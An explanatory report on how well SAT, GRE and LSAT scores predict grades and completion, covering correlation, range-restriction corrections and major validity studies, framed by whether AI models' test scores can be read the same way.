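# What SAT, GRE and LSAT scores predict for students, and whether the same prediction holds for AI

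## What does it mean to say that an admissions test predicts something?

An admissions test is a standardized test that colleges, graduate schools and law schools use to help choose among applicants. A school treats an applicant's score as a forecast of how well that person will do once enrolled, and it can check such forecasts against the grades of earlier students. Developers of AI language models (programs that are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions in words) now report their models' scores on the same tests. Whether those scores should be read the same way depends first on what the forecast consists of for students.

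### The SAT, the GRE and the LSAT

American high school students take the SAT to apply to college. College Board, the nonprofit that owns the test, scores two sections, Reading and Writing and Math, from 200 to 800 each and adds them for a total between 400 and 1600. In Reading and Writing, students interpret short passages and correct sentences. In Math, they solve problems in algebra, data analysis and some geometry. They get 64 minutes for 54 Reading and Writing questions and 70 minutes for 44 Math questions, according to *The SAT format for 2026, explained* (2026), a guide from the test-preparation company Test Ninjas. Each section has two modules, and each module includes two trial questions that do not affect the score, according to College Board's *How Scores Are Calculated*. The SAT moved from paper to computer in March 2023 abroad and in March 2024 in the United States. It is now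 adaptive, so students who do well in the first module of a section get a harder second one.

Applicants to graduate programs take the GRE General Test, which some business and law schools also accept. Its maker, Educational Testing Service (ETS), has shortened it from about three hours and 45 minutes in 2021 to just under two hours. ETS's *GRE General Test Structure* dates the current version from September 2023. ETS's *What You Need to Know About the GRE General Test* lists one 30-minute essay, 27 verbal questions and 27 quantitative questions. The verbal and quantitative scores each run from 130 to 170 and the essay score from 0 to 6, according to Kaplan, a test-preparation company. ETS (2021) describes the skills tested as unrelated to any specific field of study, so chemistry and history departments see scores on the same kind of questions.

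The LSAT is a law school admissions test made by the Law School Admission Council (LSAC). It has four 35-minute multiple-choice sections, one of which is unscored and used to try out new questions, and a separate unscored essay. Two of the scored sections are Logical Reasoning and the third is Reading Comprehension. Each Logical Reasoning question follows a short argument and asks the test-taker to find something in it, such as a flaw or a hidden assumption. LawHub's *What’s in the LSAT?* describes the Reading Comprehension passages as dense and drawn from the humanities, the sciences and fields related to law. LSAC counts the correct answers, without deducting for wrong ones, and converts the count to a scale from 120 to 180. It also gives each test-taker a percentile rank, the percentage of people in the previous three testing years who scored lower.

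An LSAT score from before August 2024, whether a student's or a model's, comes from a partly different test than a score from after it. Until June 2024 the test had a section of "logic games", puzzles that most people solve by drawing diagrams. After a settlement with two blind test-takers, who objected that they could not draw them, LSAC replaced the games with a second Logical Reasoning section (LSAC, *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT*, 2023). Since August 2026 nearly everyone has had to take the test at a test center (LSAC, *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon*, 2026). A year earlier, 39% of the 26,559 people who took the August test did so remotely (ABA Journal, *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*, 2026). From August 2027 LSAC will mix the trial questions into three longer sections, but the 77 scored questions and the scale will stay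 the same (Test Ninjas, *LSAT new format*, 2026).

### Correlation and the forecast

To find out whether scores predict anything, a researcher compares them with a later outcome, which psychologists call the criterion. For admissions tests, the criterion is usually the first-year grade average, because nearly every enrolled student has one within a year, while finishing a degree takes several years.

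The researcher then computes a correlation, written r. She first puts scores and grades into standard units: for each student she subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, which is a measure of how far people typically lie from the mean. She multiplies each student's two numbers and averages the products over all n students:

r = (1/n) Σ (score in standard units × grades in standard units)

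Students who are high on both measures, or low on both, contribute positive products, and students who are high on one and low on the other contribute negative ones. The result lies between −1 and 1. At 1, all the points on a plot of grades against scores fall on a rising straight line. At 0, no sloping straight line predicts grades better than the class average does. Real admissions tests fall well between the two. For example, LSAC's *LSAT Validity* reports a correlation of 0.40 between LSAT scores and first-year law school grades.

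The forecast comes from the regression line, the straight line through the plot that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. When scores and grades are both measured in standard deviations, the slope of this line is r. In ordinary units, the slope is r times the standard deviation of grades, divided by the standard deviation of scores. For example, a 2016 study of two law schools by Marks and Moss, which LSAC cites, found that each additional LSAT point was associated with an extra 0.016 in law school grade average, or about 0.16 for ten points.

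If the correlation between scores and grades is r = 0.42, a student who scores one standard deviation above the class mean is predicted to earn grades 0.42 standard deviations above the mean. The prediction is closer to average than the score because some of what raised the score is unrelated to grades. Actual grades scatter around these predictions with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.91 of the original spread, so knowing the score narrows the range of likely grades by only 9%. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about two thirds of students with this score will finish between 0.49 standard deviations below the class mean and 1.33 above it, and nearly one in three will finish below the mean.

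The square of r is the share of the variance in grades (the standard deviation squared) that the line accounts for. Here it is 0.18. Critics of admissions tests often quote this figure because it looks so small, and they are right that the test predicts one person's grades poorly. But a school admits hundreds of people at a time, so the errors mostly cancel in the average. A class that scores one standard deviation higher should earn grades about 0.42 of a standard deviation higher on average. For predicting that difference, r is the relevant number and r² is misleading. Scores also help when comparing two students. If one scores a standard deviation above the mean and the other a standard deviation below it, the higher scorer gets the better grades about three times in four.

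### Range restriction

A school can compute r only for the people who enrolled, and their scores differ less than applicants' scores do. In 2024–25, 65% of applicants to American law schools received an offer (Alonso, 2026, *Latest Law School Data Shows Lowest Acceptance Rate Since 2006*). Law schools as a whole are therefore not very selective, but admitted students sort themselves among schools, so each school enrolls people from a narrow band of LSAT scores. AccessLex, a nonprofit that studies legal education, puts that band at perhaps 150 to 165 in *Understanding the Impact of Range Restriction on LSAT Correlation Studies*.

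A narrow range of test scores lowers the correlation between scores and grades, even if the underlying link between them is the same. AccessLex showed this with 5,000 simulated students whose LSAT scores and first-year grades correlated at 0.45. The correlation fell to 0.19 when AccessLex kept only students with scores of 155 or more, and to 0.14 when it also dropped those above 165.

The usual repair, called Thorndike's Case II after the psychologist Robert Thorndike, estimates what the correlation would be among all applicants:

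R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among admitted students, and u is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of admitted students' scores. The formula follows if one straight line fits admitted and rejected applicants alike and grades scatter around that line equally widely at every score. If the variance of admitted students' grades is set at 1, the line accounts for r² of it and the scatter for the remaining 1 − r². Applicants' scores spread u times as widely, so among applicants the line accounts for r²u², while the scatter stays at 1 − r². The total is 1 − r² + r²u², and R is the square root of the line's share of that total.

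Suppose r = 0.35 and u = 1.5. The numerator is 0.525, the denominator is √1.153 or 1.074, and R comes to 0.49.

Critics distrust the correction partly because the result depends so much on u. With the same r of 0.35, the corrected correlation is 0.41 if u is 1.2 and 0.60 if u is 2. LSAC raises its LSAT correlation from 0.40 to 0.60, which would take a u of about 1.7 in this formula. The value of u depends on whether "applicants" means the people who applied to one school, the people who applied to any school, or everyone who took the test, and the organization that decides is often the one that sells the test.

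They also point out that nobody can check the assumptions for rejected applicants, who never get grades. There are good reasons to expect the assumptions to fail somewhat. Grades have a ceiling, so the line relating them to scores tends to flatten near the top. Applicants with low scores usually get in because something else in their file is strong. If that strength also helps with coursework, they will do better than the rejected low scorers would have done. The line among admitted students is then too flat, and the corrected figure comes out too low, so not all the errors make the test look more predictive than it is.

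The AccessLex simulation probably contains an error of this sort. If its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 10 points, a cutoff at 155 gives a u of roughly 1.9, and the formula raises the correlation from 0.19 to only about 0.35, well short of the true 0.45, possibly because the simulated grades stop at 4.00. AccessLex claims only that a corrected figure is likely to be closer to the truth than a raw one. That seems right for a school that wants to know how well scores would predict grades among its applicants. A school that wants to know how well they predict grades among its current students should use the raw correlation.

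### What a test adds to earlier grades

Admissions officers have an applicant's earlier grades in front of them before they look at any test score. What they need to know is how much the forecast improves when they add the score, which psychologists call the test's incremental validity. It depends on how far the test and the earlier grades overlap. If r₁ is the correlation of earlier grades with later ones, r₂ that of test scores with later grades, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two predictors, then the best weighted combination of both has a correlation R with later grades given by

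R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose high school grades correlate with college grades at 0.40 and test scores correlate with them at 0.35. If the two predictors were unrelated, together they would correlate with college grades at 0.53. If they correlate with each other at 0.45, the combined figure is 0.44, which is only 0.04 higher than for high school grades alone. If they correlate with each other at 0.875, the test adds nothing to the prediction, even though its own correlation with college grades is still 0.35.

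Some published figures are easy to misread. When the LSAT and undergraduate grades are used together to predict first-year law grades, LSAC attributes about 59% of the prediction to the LSAT and the other 41% to undergraduate grades. Those shares add up to 100% however accurate the prediction is, so they don't show how much accuracy a law school would lose by dropping the test.

A test can also stop improving a prediction once better information is available. AccessLex found a link between LSAT scores and results on the bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, at 5 of 19 law schools. Even at those schools, the link had usually faded by the second year, when law school grades were a better predictor. Range restriction may have made the link look weaker than it is.

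### Validity belongs to an interpretation

LSAT scores may be decent evidence about first-year grades and weaker evidence about the bar exam. This is why measurement specialists no longer call a test valid without saying what it is valid for. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a given use. Accordingly, LSAC offers its correlations as evidence for using LSAT scores in law school admission and cautions against using the scores for anything else.

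The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned the definition into a working method called the argument-based approach. Anyone who wants to use a score first writes out every inference that leads from the answers to the decision, then looks for evidence on each. For the LSAT, LSAC must mark 77 answers accurately and convert the number of right answers to the correct scale. The user then assumes that the person would do about as well on a different set of similar questions, extrapolates to performance in law school, and decides that the forecast is good enough to admit or reject someone. Correlations with grades are mainly evidence about the extrapolation. Strong evidence for the other inferences cannot make up for one that fails.

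People often defend or attack the extrapolation by comparing the test questions with the work students do later. LawHub argues that law students, like LSAT test-takers, must read dense texts closely and take arguments apart. FairTest, a group critical of standardized testing, uses the same kind of reasoning against the SAT in *Digital SAT*, objecting that College Board has removed passages longer than 150 words although college students have to read much longer texts. College Board maintains that the test still measures the same things. Resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems for either side. Test Ninjas reports that when LSAC removed the logic games, a whole scored section, its analysis of more than 200,000 test sessions found that the correlation with first-year grades changed by less than 0.01. Only later grades can show whether shorter passages have made the SAT less predictive.

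Later grades can show that a test predicts something only for a group of students. A correlation can be calculated only across people who differ from one another. With one student's score and grade, both deviations from the mean are zero, so r is zero divided by zero. An admissions officer who forecasts one applicant's grades uses the line fitted to earlier students' scores and grades, and assumes that the applicant belongs with those students, who are called the reference population. A language model's LSAT score has no line of its own either, so anyone who reads it as a forecast is using the students' line.

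## How well do SAT scores predict college grades and graduation?

Most large studies of the SAT come from College Board, which has an interest in colleges using its test, so its methods deserve a close look. But colleges supply the grades, and College Board publishes the raw correlations next to the corrected ones, so skeptics can use its data too.

### College Board's studies

College Board introduced a redesigned SAT in 2016. Westrick, Marini and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of the SAT for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention*, matched scores on the new test to the first-year grades of 223,858 students who entered 171 four-year colleges in 2017. They calculated the correlation separately at each college, so that differences in grading standards between colleges could not distort it, then averaged the results, giving larger colleges more weight. SAT scores correlated with first-year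 grades at 0.32, self-reported high school grades at 0.33, and the two combined at 0.42.

Correcting for range restriction raises these figures to 0.51, 0.53 and 0.61. The correction is based on all 1.7 million 2017 high school graduates who took the SAT, so the corrected figures estimate how well scores would predict grades at a hypothetical college that enrolled a cross-section of those test takers. For a college choosing among its own applicants, the correlation between SAT scores and grades is probably between 0.32 and 0.51.

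College Board says that adding the SAT to high school grades gives "15% more predictive power" than grades alone. This refers to the 15% increase in the correlation, from 0.53 to 0.61. But with the raw correlations, adding the SAT makes the typical error in predicting a student's college grades only about 4% smaller.

*SAT Score Relationships with College GPA* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2024) followed students who entered 70 colleges in 2018 through their fourth year. The table gives the raw correlations between SAT scores and college grades, with corrected correlations in parentheses.

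| Colleges and grades | SAT | High school grades | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 colleges, first year | 0.32 (0.51) | 0.33 (0.53) | 0.42 (0.61) |
| 70 colleges, first year | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.37 (0.57) | 0.43 (0.63) |
| 70 colleges, through fourth year | 0.31 (0.52) | 0.35 (0.57) | 0.41 (0.63) |
| Less selective public, first year | 0.32 (0.50) | 0.40 (0.57) | 0.44 (0.62) |
| More selective public, first year | 0.31 (0.55) | 0.27 (0.56) | 0.38 (0.64) |
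| Less selective private, first year | 0.38 (0.56) | 0.42 (0.59) | 0.49 (0.66) |
| More selective private, first year | 0.35 (0.60) | 0.33 (0.59) | 0.43 (0.68) |

The correlations hardly change between the first year and the fourth, which is evidence against the common criticism that the SAT predicts only first-year grades. However, a fourth-year average includes first-year grades, which helps keep the correlation high. The fourth-year figures also cover only the 83,795 students, out of 111,899, who had stayed at the same college or graduated from it. Their grades vary much less than the whole entering class's did, which probably lowers the correlation.

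All of these students took the SAT on paper, and there is less evidence for the digital test. College Board's *SAT Validity*, a list of its own research, includes a pilot study in which digital scores predicted first-year grades as well as paper scores do and improved predictions based on high school grades. That offers some reassurance to those who, like FairTest, worry about the shorter reading passages. The list has only one study of digital scores from regular use of the test, and it covers international students at American colleges. Their scores also predicted grades and added to the predictive power of high school grades. A national study of American students could hardly have appeared yet, because most of those who took the digital SAT as high school juniors in spring 2024, when it was introduced in the United States, finished their first year of college in spring 2026.

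Texas's higher education board recently commissioned researchers at Texas A&M University to compare the SAT with the ACT and the Classic Learning Test. According to College Board's press release *SAT Ranked Best College Entrance Exam*, the researchers found that the SAT had the strongest evidence base for predicting college success. College Board had supplied results for more than 117,000 students at 14 public universities. Having the strongest evidence base doesn't necessarily mean that SAT scores correlate more highly with college success than scores on the other two tests.

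### "Only about a quarter of the variance"

Critics often say that SAT scores explain only about a quarter of the variance in college grades. They get this figure by squaring the corrected correlation of 0.51. Squaring the raw correlation of 0.32 would lower it to about a tenth.

Defenders reply with average grades. In the data of Westrick and colleagues, first-year averages climb steadily with SAT scores:

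| SAT total | Average first-year grades |
|---|---|
| 600–790 | 2.17 |
| 800–990 | 2.50 |
| 1000–1190 | 2.88 |
| 1200–1390 | 3.23 |
| 1400–1600 | 3.51 |

Students in the top band average a full letter grade more than students in the 800–990 band, which doesn't look like a weak predictor.

Both sides are describing the same data. The differences between these five averages account for only about 13% of the variance in grades, because grades vary almost as much within a band (a standard deviation of about 0.76) as across the whole sample (0.81). Yet if grades within each band roughly follow a bell curve, a student from the top band will have better grades than one from the 800–990 band about five times in six.

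Comparing distant score bands makes the SAT look more useful for admissions than it is, because few admissions officers have to choose between an applicant with a 900 and one with a 1500. Between neighboring bands, the gap in college grades is about a third of a grade point, and the student from the higher band earns better grades only about five times in eight.

Westrick and colleagues estimate that a student with a B average in high school and an SAT score of 1000 has a 57% chance of a first-year college average of at least 2.5, which is between a C+ and a B−. For a student with the same high school grades and a score of 1400, the chance is 82%. That is a large difference for an adviser deciding which students need help, but nearly one in five of the students with 1400 will still fall below 2.5.

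### Test scores against high school grades

Across College Board's samples as a whole, high school grades predict college grades slightly better than SAT scores do. At the most selective private colleges, test scores predict college grades much better than high school grades do. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the records of 14,620 students who entered several of the Ivy-Plus colleges (the eight Ivy League colleges plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) between 2017 and 2023. The study predicted first-year grades from test scores and high school grades together, holding constant race, gender, family income and other facts from the application.

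Students with a perfect score (1600 on the SAT or 36 on the ACT) earned first-year averages 0.43 higher than students with a 1200 or a 25. This is nearly one standard deviation of grades at these colleges, where the average is about 3.5. By contrast, first-year averages were less than 0.1 higher for students with a high school average of 4.0 than for students with a 3.2, although that gap is as large among applicants as the 400-point SAT gap. The claim that test scores are four times as predictive as high school grades rests on this comparison. Without any controls, test scores accounted for 18.6% of the variance in first-year grades, and adding high school grades raised this to only 18.9%. According to Friedman and colleagues, Brown, Caltech, Dartmouth, Harvard, Stanford and Yale all cited the research when they went back to requiring tests.

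The study also checked whether scores understate what disadvantaged students can do. If expensive coaching inflated rich students' scores, a poor student with a 1400 would be better prepared than a rich student with a 1400, and should earn better grades in college. Friedman and colleagues found no sign of this. Among students with a 1400, those from less advantaged high schools earned grades 0.03 lower than the others, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Students whose parents had not gone to college earned grades 0.07 lower than other students with the same score, and students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups earned grades 0.11 lower. If anything, the scores slightly overpredicted these students' grades. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence of calibration bias. This finding doesn't explain why average scores differ between groups, and the method can't detect any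 bias that college grading shares with the test.

At public universities, high school grades can predict graduation much better than test scores do. Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, studied students who entered a large urban system between 2010 and 2019. A one-standard-deviation difference in high school grades was four to six times as predictive of graduating within six years as a one-standard-deviation difference in SAT scores. When the researchers forecast results for students who entered from 2020 to 2024, leaving out test scores made the forecasts only slightly less accurate. Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark (2020) found something similar among students from Chicago's public schools. According to Friedman and colleagues' summary of that study, ACT scores barely helped predict who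 would finish college within six years, while high school grades helped much more.

Results from the University of California conflict. Saul Geiser and Maria Veronica Santelices (2007) found that high school grades were better predictors than test scores, but a faculty task force found the reverse in 2020. The university stopped considering SAT scores that year despite the task force's findings, and some of its faculty now want them back. The *New York Times* supported them in a July 2026 editorial, which FairTest disputed in *Response to NYT Editorial* (2026). Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, also argues against a return in *University of California admissions and the SAT* (2026). He objects that the task force pooled campuses with different grading standards and did not adjust for how the university had selected its students.

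Much of the disagreement arises because the studies sample different students. Allensworth told The Brown Daily Herald (*SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools*, 2024) that her study covered students before colleges had selected them, whereas Ivy-Plus students often have nearly identical, near-perfect high school grades. This is range restriction again, this time in high school grades. It also appears in Marini and colleagues' data on public universities, where the raw correlation between high school and college grades is 0.40 at less selective universities and 0.27 at more selective ones. After correction for range restriction, the correlations are 0.57 and 0.56.

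But a lack of variation can't be the whole explanation. The Ivy-Plus comparison uses the slope of the prediction line, which a narrow range should leave roughly unchanged. Westrick and colleagues report that, among students nationally who scored 1400 or more, those with an A average in high school had first-year college grades of 3.54, and those with a B average had 2.87. That is a difference of 0.67 for one point of high school average, compared with about 0.10 in the Ivy-Plus data. The national figure is only a rough benchmark because it mixes students from many colleges.

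Selection probably accounts for part of the difference. Students who get into an Ivy-Plus college with a 3.2 high school GPA usually have some other strength, which makes high school grades look less predictive, just as it can for test scores. Rothstein compares this to professional basketball, where height predicts performance poorly because any short player who makes it must be exceptionally good. The effect favors the SAT only if admissions officers gave more weight to high school grades than to test scores.

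High schools also grade differently, so a 3.7 at a demanding school may reflect more learning than a 4.0 at an easy one. When Friedman and colleagues compared only students who attended the same high school, the slope for high school grades rose by more than half, and the advantage of test scores over grades fell from about four times to a little over two times.

More generally, test scores may be becoming better predictors relative to high school grades. College Board's *Pre and Post Covid College Readiness* reports that high school grades rose after the pandemic while test scores fell. Its *Using SAT Math Scores to Identify Risk of Low Performance* compares students at the same 57 colleges in 2018 and 2023. In both years, SAT Math scores predicted which students would get a D, fail or withdraw from a first-year math course, and the prediction was stronger in 2023.

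### Returning for a second year and graduating

A student can earn decent grades and still leave college, so whether SAT scores predict graduation has to be tested separately. In a sample of 204,504 students at 156 colleges, Westrick and colleagues found that 72% of students with SAT scores of 800–990 returned to the same college for a second year, compared with 92% of those who scored 1400 or more. The study counted students who transferred as not returning.

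These percentages make the link look stronger than it is. The correlation with returning is about 0.18 for SAT scores and 0.19 for high school grades, calculated from the averages that Westrick and colleagues give for students who returned and students who did not. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, especially when five in six students have the same outcome, but the correlation for first-year college grades is still about 0.41.

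Much of the gap in return rates between score bands also comes from the colleges that students attend. Among students with an A average in high school, 77% of those scoring 800–990 returned, compared with 93% of those scoring 1400 or more, a gap of 16 percentage points. When Westrick and colleagues estimated the relationship between scores and returning within each college and averaged the results, A students in the lowest tenth of SAT scores had an 84% chance of returning and those in the highest tenth had a 90% chance, a gap of 6 points.

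Students who do badly in their first year are more likely to return if their college is selective. Westrick and colleagues looked at students whose first-year grades fell more than 1.5 standard deviations below the forecast. At colleges that admit less than a quarter of applicants, 83% of these students came back, compared with 28% at colleges that admit more than three quarters. The study can't distinguish between possible reasons, such as better advising, more financial aid, or students' reluctance to give up a place that was hard to get.

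The evidence that SAT scores predict graduation is strongest for technical degrees completed in four years. College Board's *Relationship Between SAT Scores and Postsecondary STEM Success* covers students majoring in science, technology, engineering or math. Among those with an A average in high school, 71% with SAT scores of 1200–1390 completed their STEM degree in four years, compared with 59% of those with scores of 1000–1190.

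High school grades usually predict better than test scores over a longer period and across all subjects. Joyce and colleagues' result and the Chicago one are both about graduating within six years. *What Matters Most for College Completion*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, reports the same pattern at four-year colleges. Among students with similar test scores, those with better high school grades were much more likely to graduate. Test scores made little difference among students with similar high school grades, except that students who scored below 800 were noticeably less likely to finish.

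This is roughly what one would expect, because getting a degree means turning up and handing in work for years, including in courses one doesn't like, and a high school average reflects several years of doing just that. Friedman and colleagues point out that high school grades partly capture attendance, whereas a test measures only students who showed up that day. It is hard to tell from either measure whether a student will run out of money or have to go home to look after a parent.

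The University of California now admits students without seeing their SAT scores, which provides a weak test of how well scores predict college outcomes. Its first-year retention dipped during the pandemic and then recovered, and Rothstein reports that it was higher for students who entered in 2024 than for those who entered in 2018 or 2019. This is consistent with scores having only a small link to retention, but retention could also have held up because campuses gave struggling students more help. It also doesn't show that scores have stopped predicting grades.

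### Family income

Rothstein mainly objects that the SAT predicts college grades largely because it measures family income. Students from richer families tend to go to better high schools, score higher on the test and have an easier time in college. Anything that is correlated with income will therefore predict grades to some extent, whether or not it measures preparation.

To check this, researchers predict grades from test scores and high school grades, then add students' backgrounds to the model and see how much of the SAT's coefficient remains. Rothstein collects four such comparisons. Two use University of California data, from his own 2004 study and the task force's report. The other two are Ivy-Plus studies, by Friedman and colleagues and by Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman (2026). The second of these predicts employment at a prestigious firm rather than grades. The units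 differ across studies, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Students and outcome | SAT coefficient, before and after controls | Share remaining | High school grades coefficient, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, 1990s, first-year grades | 0.906, 0.725 | 80% | 0.583, 0.604 |
| University of California, 2015 data, first-year grades | 0.38, 0.34 | 89% | 0.22, 0.34 |
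| Ivy-Plus, first-year grades | 0.166, 0.099 | 59% | 0.105, 0.154 |
| Ivy-Plus, job at a prestigious firm | 0.207, 0.131 | 63% | 0.037, 0.156 |

More than half of the SAT's coefficient remains in every comparison. Rothstein reports steeper declines because he measures the SAT's coefficient relative to that of high school grades, and this ratio also falls when the coefficient for high school grades rises, as it does in all four rows. The ratio is useful for deciding which of the two predictors to rely on, but it is a poor measure of how much of the SAT's predictive power reflects family income. Rothstein also writes that, among students with similar backgrounds, the SAT is the weaker predictor even in the task force's analysis, but the coefficients he cites from that analysis are both 0.34.

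The surviving share could be too low or too high. The Ivy-Plus studies control for each student's high school. If a well-funded school teaches more math, its graduates really are better prepared, and comparing students only with others from the same school ignores that difference. But Friedman and colleagues know family income only for students who applied for financial aid, and they sort those students into only three groups, so some of the influence of income probably remains in the SAT's coefficient.

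Even with a perfect estimate, colleges would still have to decide whether to use the part of the forecast that comes from family background. Rothstein observes that the value of the parents' car would also predict grades, but he thinks a public university has good reason to ignore such information, however accurate.

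## How well do the GRE and the LSAT predict grades and completion?

Almost everyone who applies to graduate school or law school has done well enough in college to finish it, so applicants are fairly alike before any school turns anyone down. Range restriction therefore comes up in most of the arguments about these two tests. As with the SAT, people who work for test makers write some of the research. *Assessment for Admission, Placement, and Outcomes in Higher Education* (2025), a chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement*, was written by Camara, Liu and Mattern, who work for LSAC, ETS and NBME, which makes licensing exams for doctors. But critics of the GRE have also done large studies, and their raw figures for how well it predicts grades are fairly close to those of its defenders.

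### Grades in graduate school

*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) pooled results from 1,753 samples with 82,659 graduate students. It drew on journals, dissertations and unpublished data from ETS, so it did not depend only on what journals published. The table gives the average raw correlation with each outcome, with the corrected correlation in parentheses. Subject Tests are separate GRE exams, each on one field, such as psychology or chemistry.

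| Outcome | Verbal | Quantitative | Subject Test | Undergraduate grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year graduate grades | 0.24 (0.34) | 0.24 (0.38) | 0.34 (0.45) | 0.30 (0.33) |
| Graduate grades over two or more years | 0.23 (0.34) | 0.21 (0.32) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.28 (0.30) |
| Comprehensive exams | 0.34 (0.44) | 0.19 (0.26) | 0.43 (0.51) | 0.12 (0.12) |
| Faculty ratings | 0.23 (0.42) | 0.25 (0.47) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.35) |
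| Research output | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.17 (0.21) | no data |
| Citations of published work | 0.13 (0.17) | 0.17 (0.23) | 0.20 (0.24) | no data |
| Completing the degree | 0.14 (0.18) | 0.14 (0.20) | 0.32 (0.39) | 0.12 (0.12) |

The corrected figures for grades and faculty ratings combine two adjustments, one of which is for range restriction. Kuncel and colleagues compared enrolled students with test-takers who intended to study in the same area, a narrower group than everyone who takes the GRE. Enrolled students' verbal scores varied about 77% as much as those test-takers' scores, and adjusting for this raises the correlation between verbal scores and grades from 0.23 to about 0.29.

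Most of the remaining rise to 0.34 comes from a second adjustment, for unreliable grades. A student's average depends partly on which courses she takes and who marks them, and this noise lowers the correlation between grades and test scores. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the grades' reliability estimates what it would be without the noise. Kuncel and colleagues argue that the adjustment is justified because schools care about how well students actually perform. That is reasonable, but a department that wants to know how well scores predict the averages on its transcripts needs the correlation without this adjustment.

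The choice between raw and corrected figures matters most for faculty ratings. In the raw figures, scores predict ratings about as well as they predict grades. The corrected figures for ratings are much higher because Kuncel and colleagues assumed that the ratings had a reliability of only 0.52, a value taken from research on how supervisors rate employees. Without that assumption, the correlation between verbal scores and ratings would be about 0.29 instead of 0.42.

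The corrected figures also make the GRE look stronger relative to undergraduate grades, because Kuncel and colleagues did not correct the figures for undergraduate grades for range restriction. In the uncorrected figures, undergraduate grades predict graduate grades slightly better than the verbal or quantitative score does. GRE scores and undergraduate grades predict better together than either does alone. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that the verbal and quantitative scores combined correlate at 0.46 with a mixture of graduate grades and faculty ratings, and that adding undergraduate grades raises the correlation to 0.53.

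Verbal scores predicted first-year grades somewhat less well among students whose first language was not English. The corrected correlation was 0.22 for these students, compared with 0.34 for the main sample.

### Is the GRE's prediction only 4%?

In *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2023) analyzed 1,659 correlations from 201 studies. They found that GRE scores accounted for 4% of the variance in overall graduate grades, compared with the 11.6% they calculated from Kuncel and colleagues' results. They recommend that programs drop the test.

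Most of the gap between 11.6% and 4% of variance explained comes from comparing corrected correlations with an uncorrected one. Feldon and colleagues got 11.6% by averaging Kuncel and colleagues' corrected correlations for the verbal, quantitative and analytical sections and squaring the result. Their own 4% is the square of an uncorrected correlation of 0.20. Averaging and squaring Kuncel and colleagues' uncorrected correlations gives a figure much closer to 4%.

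| | Kuncel and colleagues, corrected | Kuncel and colleagues, raw | Feldon and colleagues, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grades: correlation | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Overall grades: share of variance | 11.6% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| First-year grades: correlation | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| First-year grades: share of variance | 13.0% | 5.8% | 2.6% |

About 85% of the apparent disagreement between the Feldon and Kuncel analyses disappears for overall grades. A real difference remains for first-year grades, for which Feldon and colleagues had only 14 studies, while Kuncel and colleagues had more than a thousand samples, many from ETS.

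Feldon and colleagues discuss range restriction as a limitation but do not correct for it. They also emphasize that 62% of the correlations were not statistically significant, and they mistakenly treat those as showing no predictive value. The median study had 105 students. If the true correlation were 0.18 everywhere, which is their average across all outcomes, a study of that size would get a nonsignificant result about 55% of the time. Most of the nonsignificant results are therefore what one would expect from small studies of a modest correlation.

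They also report that the GRE now predicts grades less well than it used to. Their model estimates a correlation of 0.25 in 1957 and 0.16 in 2022. They suggest that the test predicts less well as the student population becomes more diverse, but the decline appears in their model even after they hold constant the shares of women and of racially minoritized students in each sample. The share of minoritized students made no detectable difference, and the GRE predicted grades better in samples with more women. Only 94 of the correlations came with enough information for this analysis, so it is weak evidence for or against the diversity explanation.

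A steady decline since 1957 is also hard to reconcile with Kuncel and colleagues' finding that the strength of the correlation between GRE scores and first-year grades was unrelated to the year of the study. Any decline may be more recent. Their data ended in 1999, and ETS has since replaced the multiple-choice Analytical section with an essay and removed analogies and antonyms from the verbal section, so their figures describe an earlier version of the test.

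Kuncel and colleagues consider a program that admits one applicant in ten. If it chose at random, half of its students would perform better than the average applicant would. Selecting on a score that correlates with performance at only 0.10 would raise that share to 57%, and a correlation of 0.41, their corrected figure for Subject Tests and grades, would raise it to 78%. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.20 gives about 64%. This is a useful gain, but comparing the test with random selection overstates what it adds, because real committees also have transcripts and letters.

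### Grades in law school

The LSAT predicts first-year grades better than the GRE does. LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) gives results for 154 law schools in its 2025 study, mostly for full-time students who entered from 2022 to 2024. LSAC calculates each correlation school by school and then averages them.

| Predictor of first-year law grades | Enrolled students | Applicants (corrected) |
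|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Undergraduate grades | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The LSAT also improves predictions based on earlier grades more than the SAT does. Among enrolled students, adding LSAT scores to undergraduate grades reduces the typical error in predicting law school grades by about 11%. The same calculation for the SAT and high school grades gave a reduction of about 4%.

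The raw correlation between LSAT scores and first-year grades ranges from 0.15 at one law school to 0.61 at another, although half of the schools fall between 0.38 and 0.47. Chance accounts for some of this variation. At a school with 457 students in the study, which is the average, chance alone would typically move the correlation by about 0.04. The standard deviation across schools is 0.08, so some of the differences are probably real, and a law school would do better to look at its own result than at the average.

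For students who took the LSAT more than once, LSAC found that the average score predicted first-year grades slightly better than the highest score, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.38. This makes sense if a person's highest score is partly due to luck.

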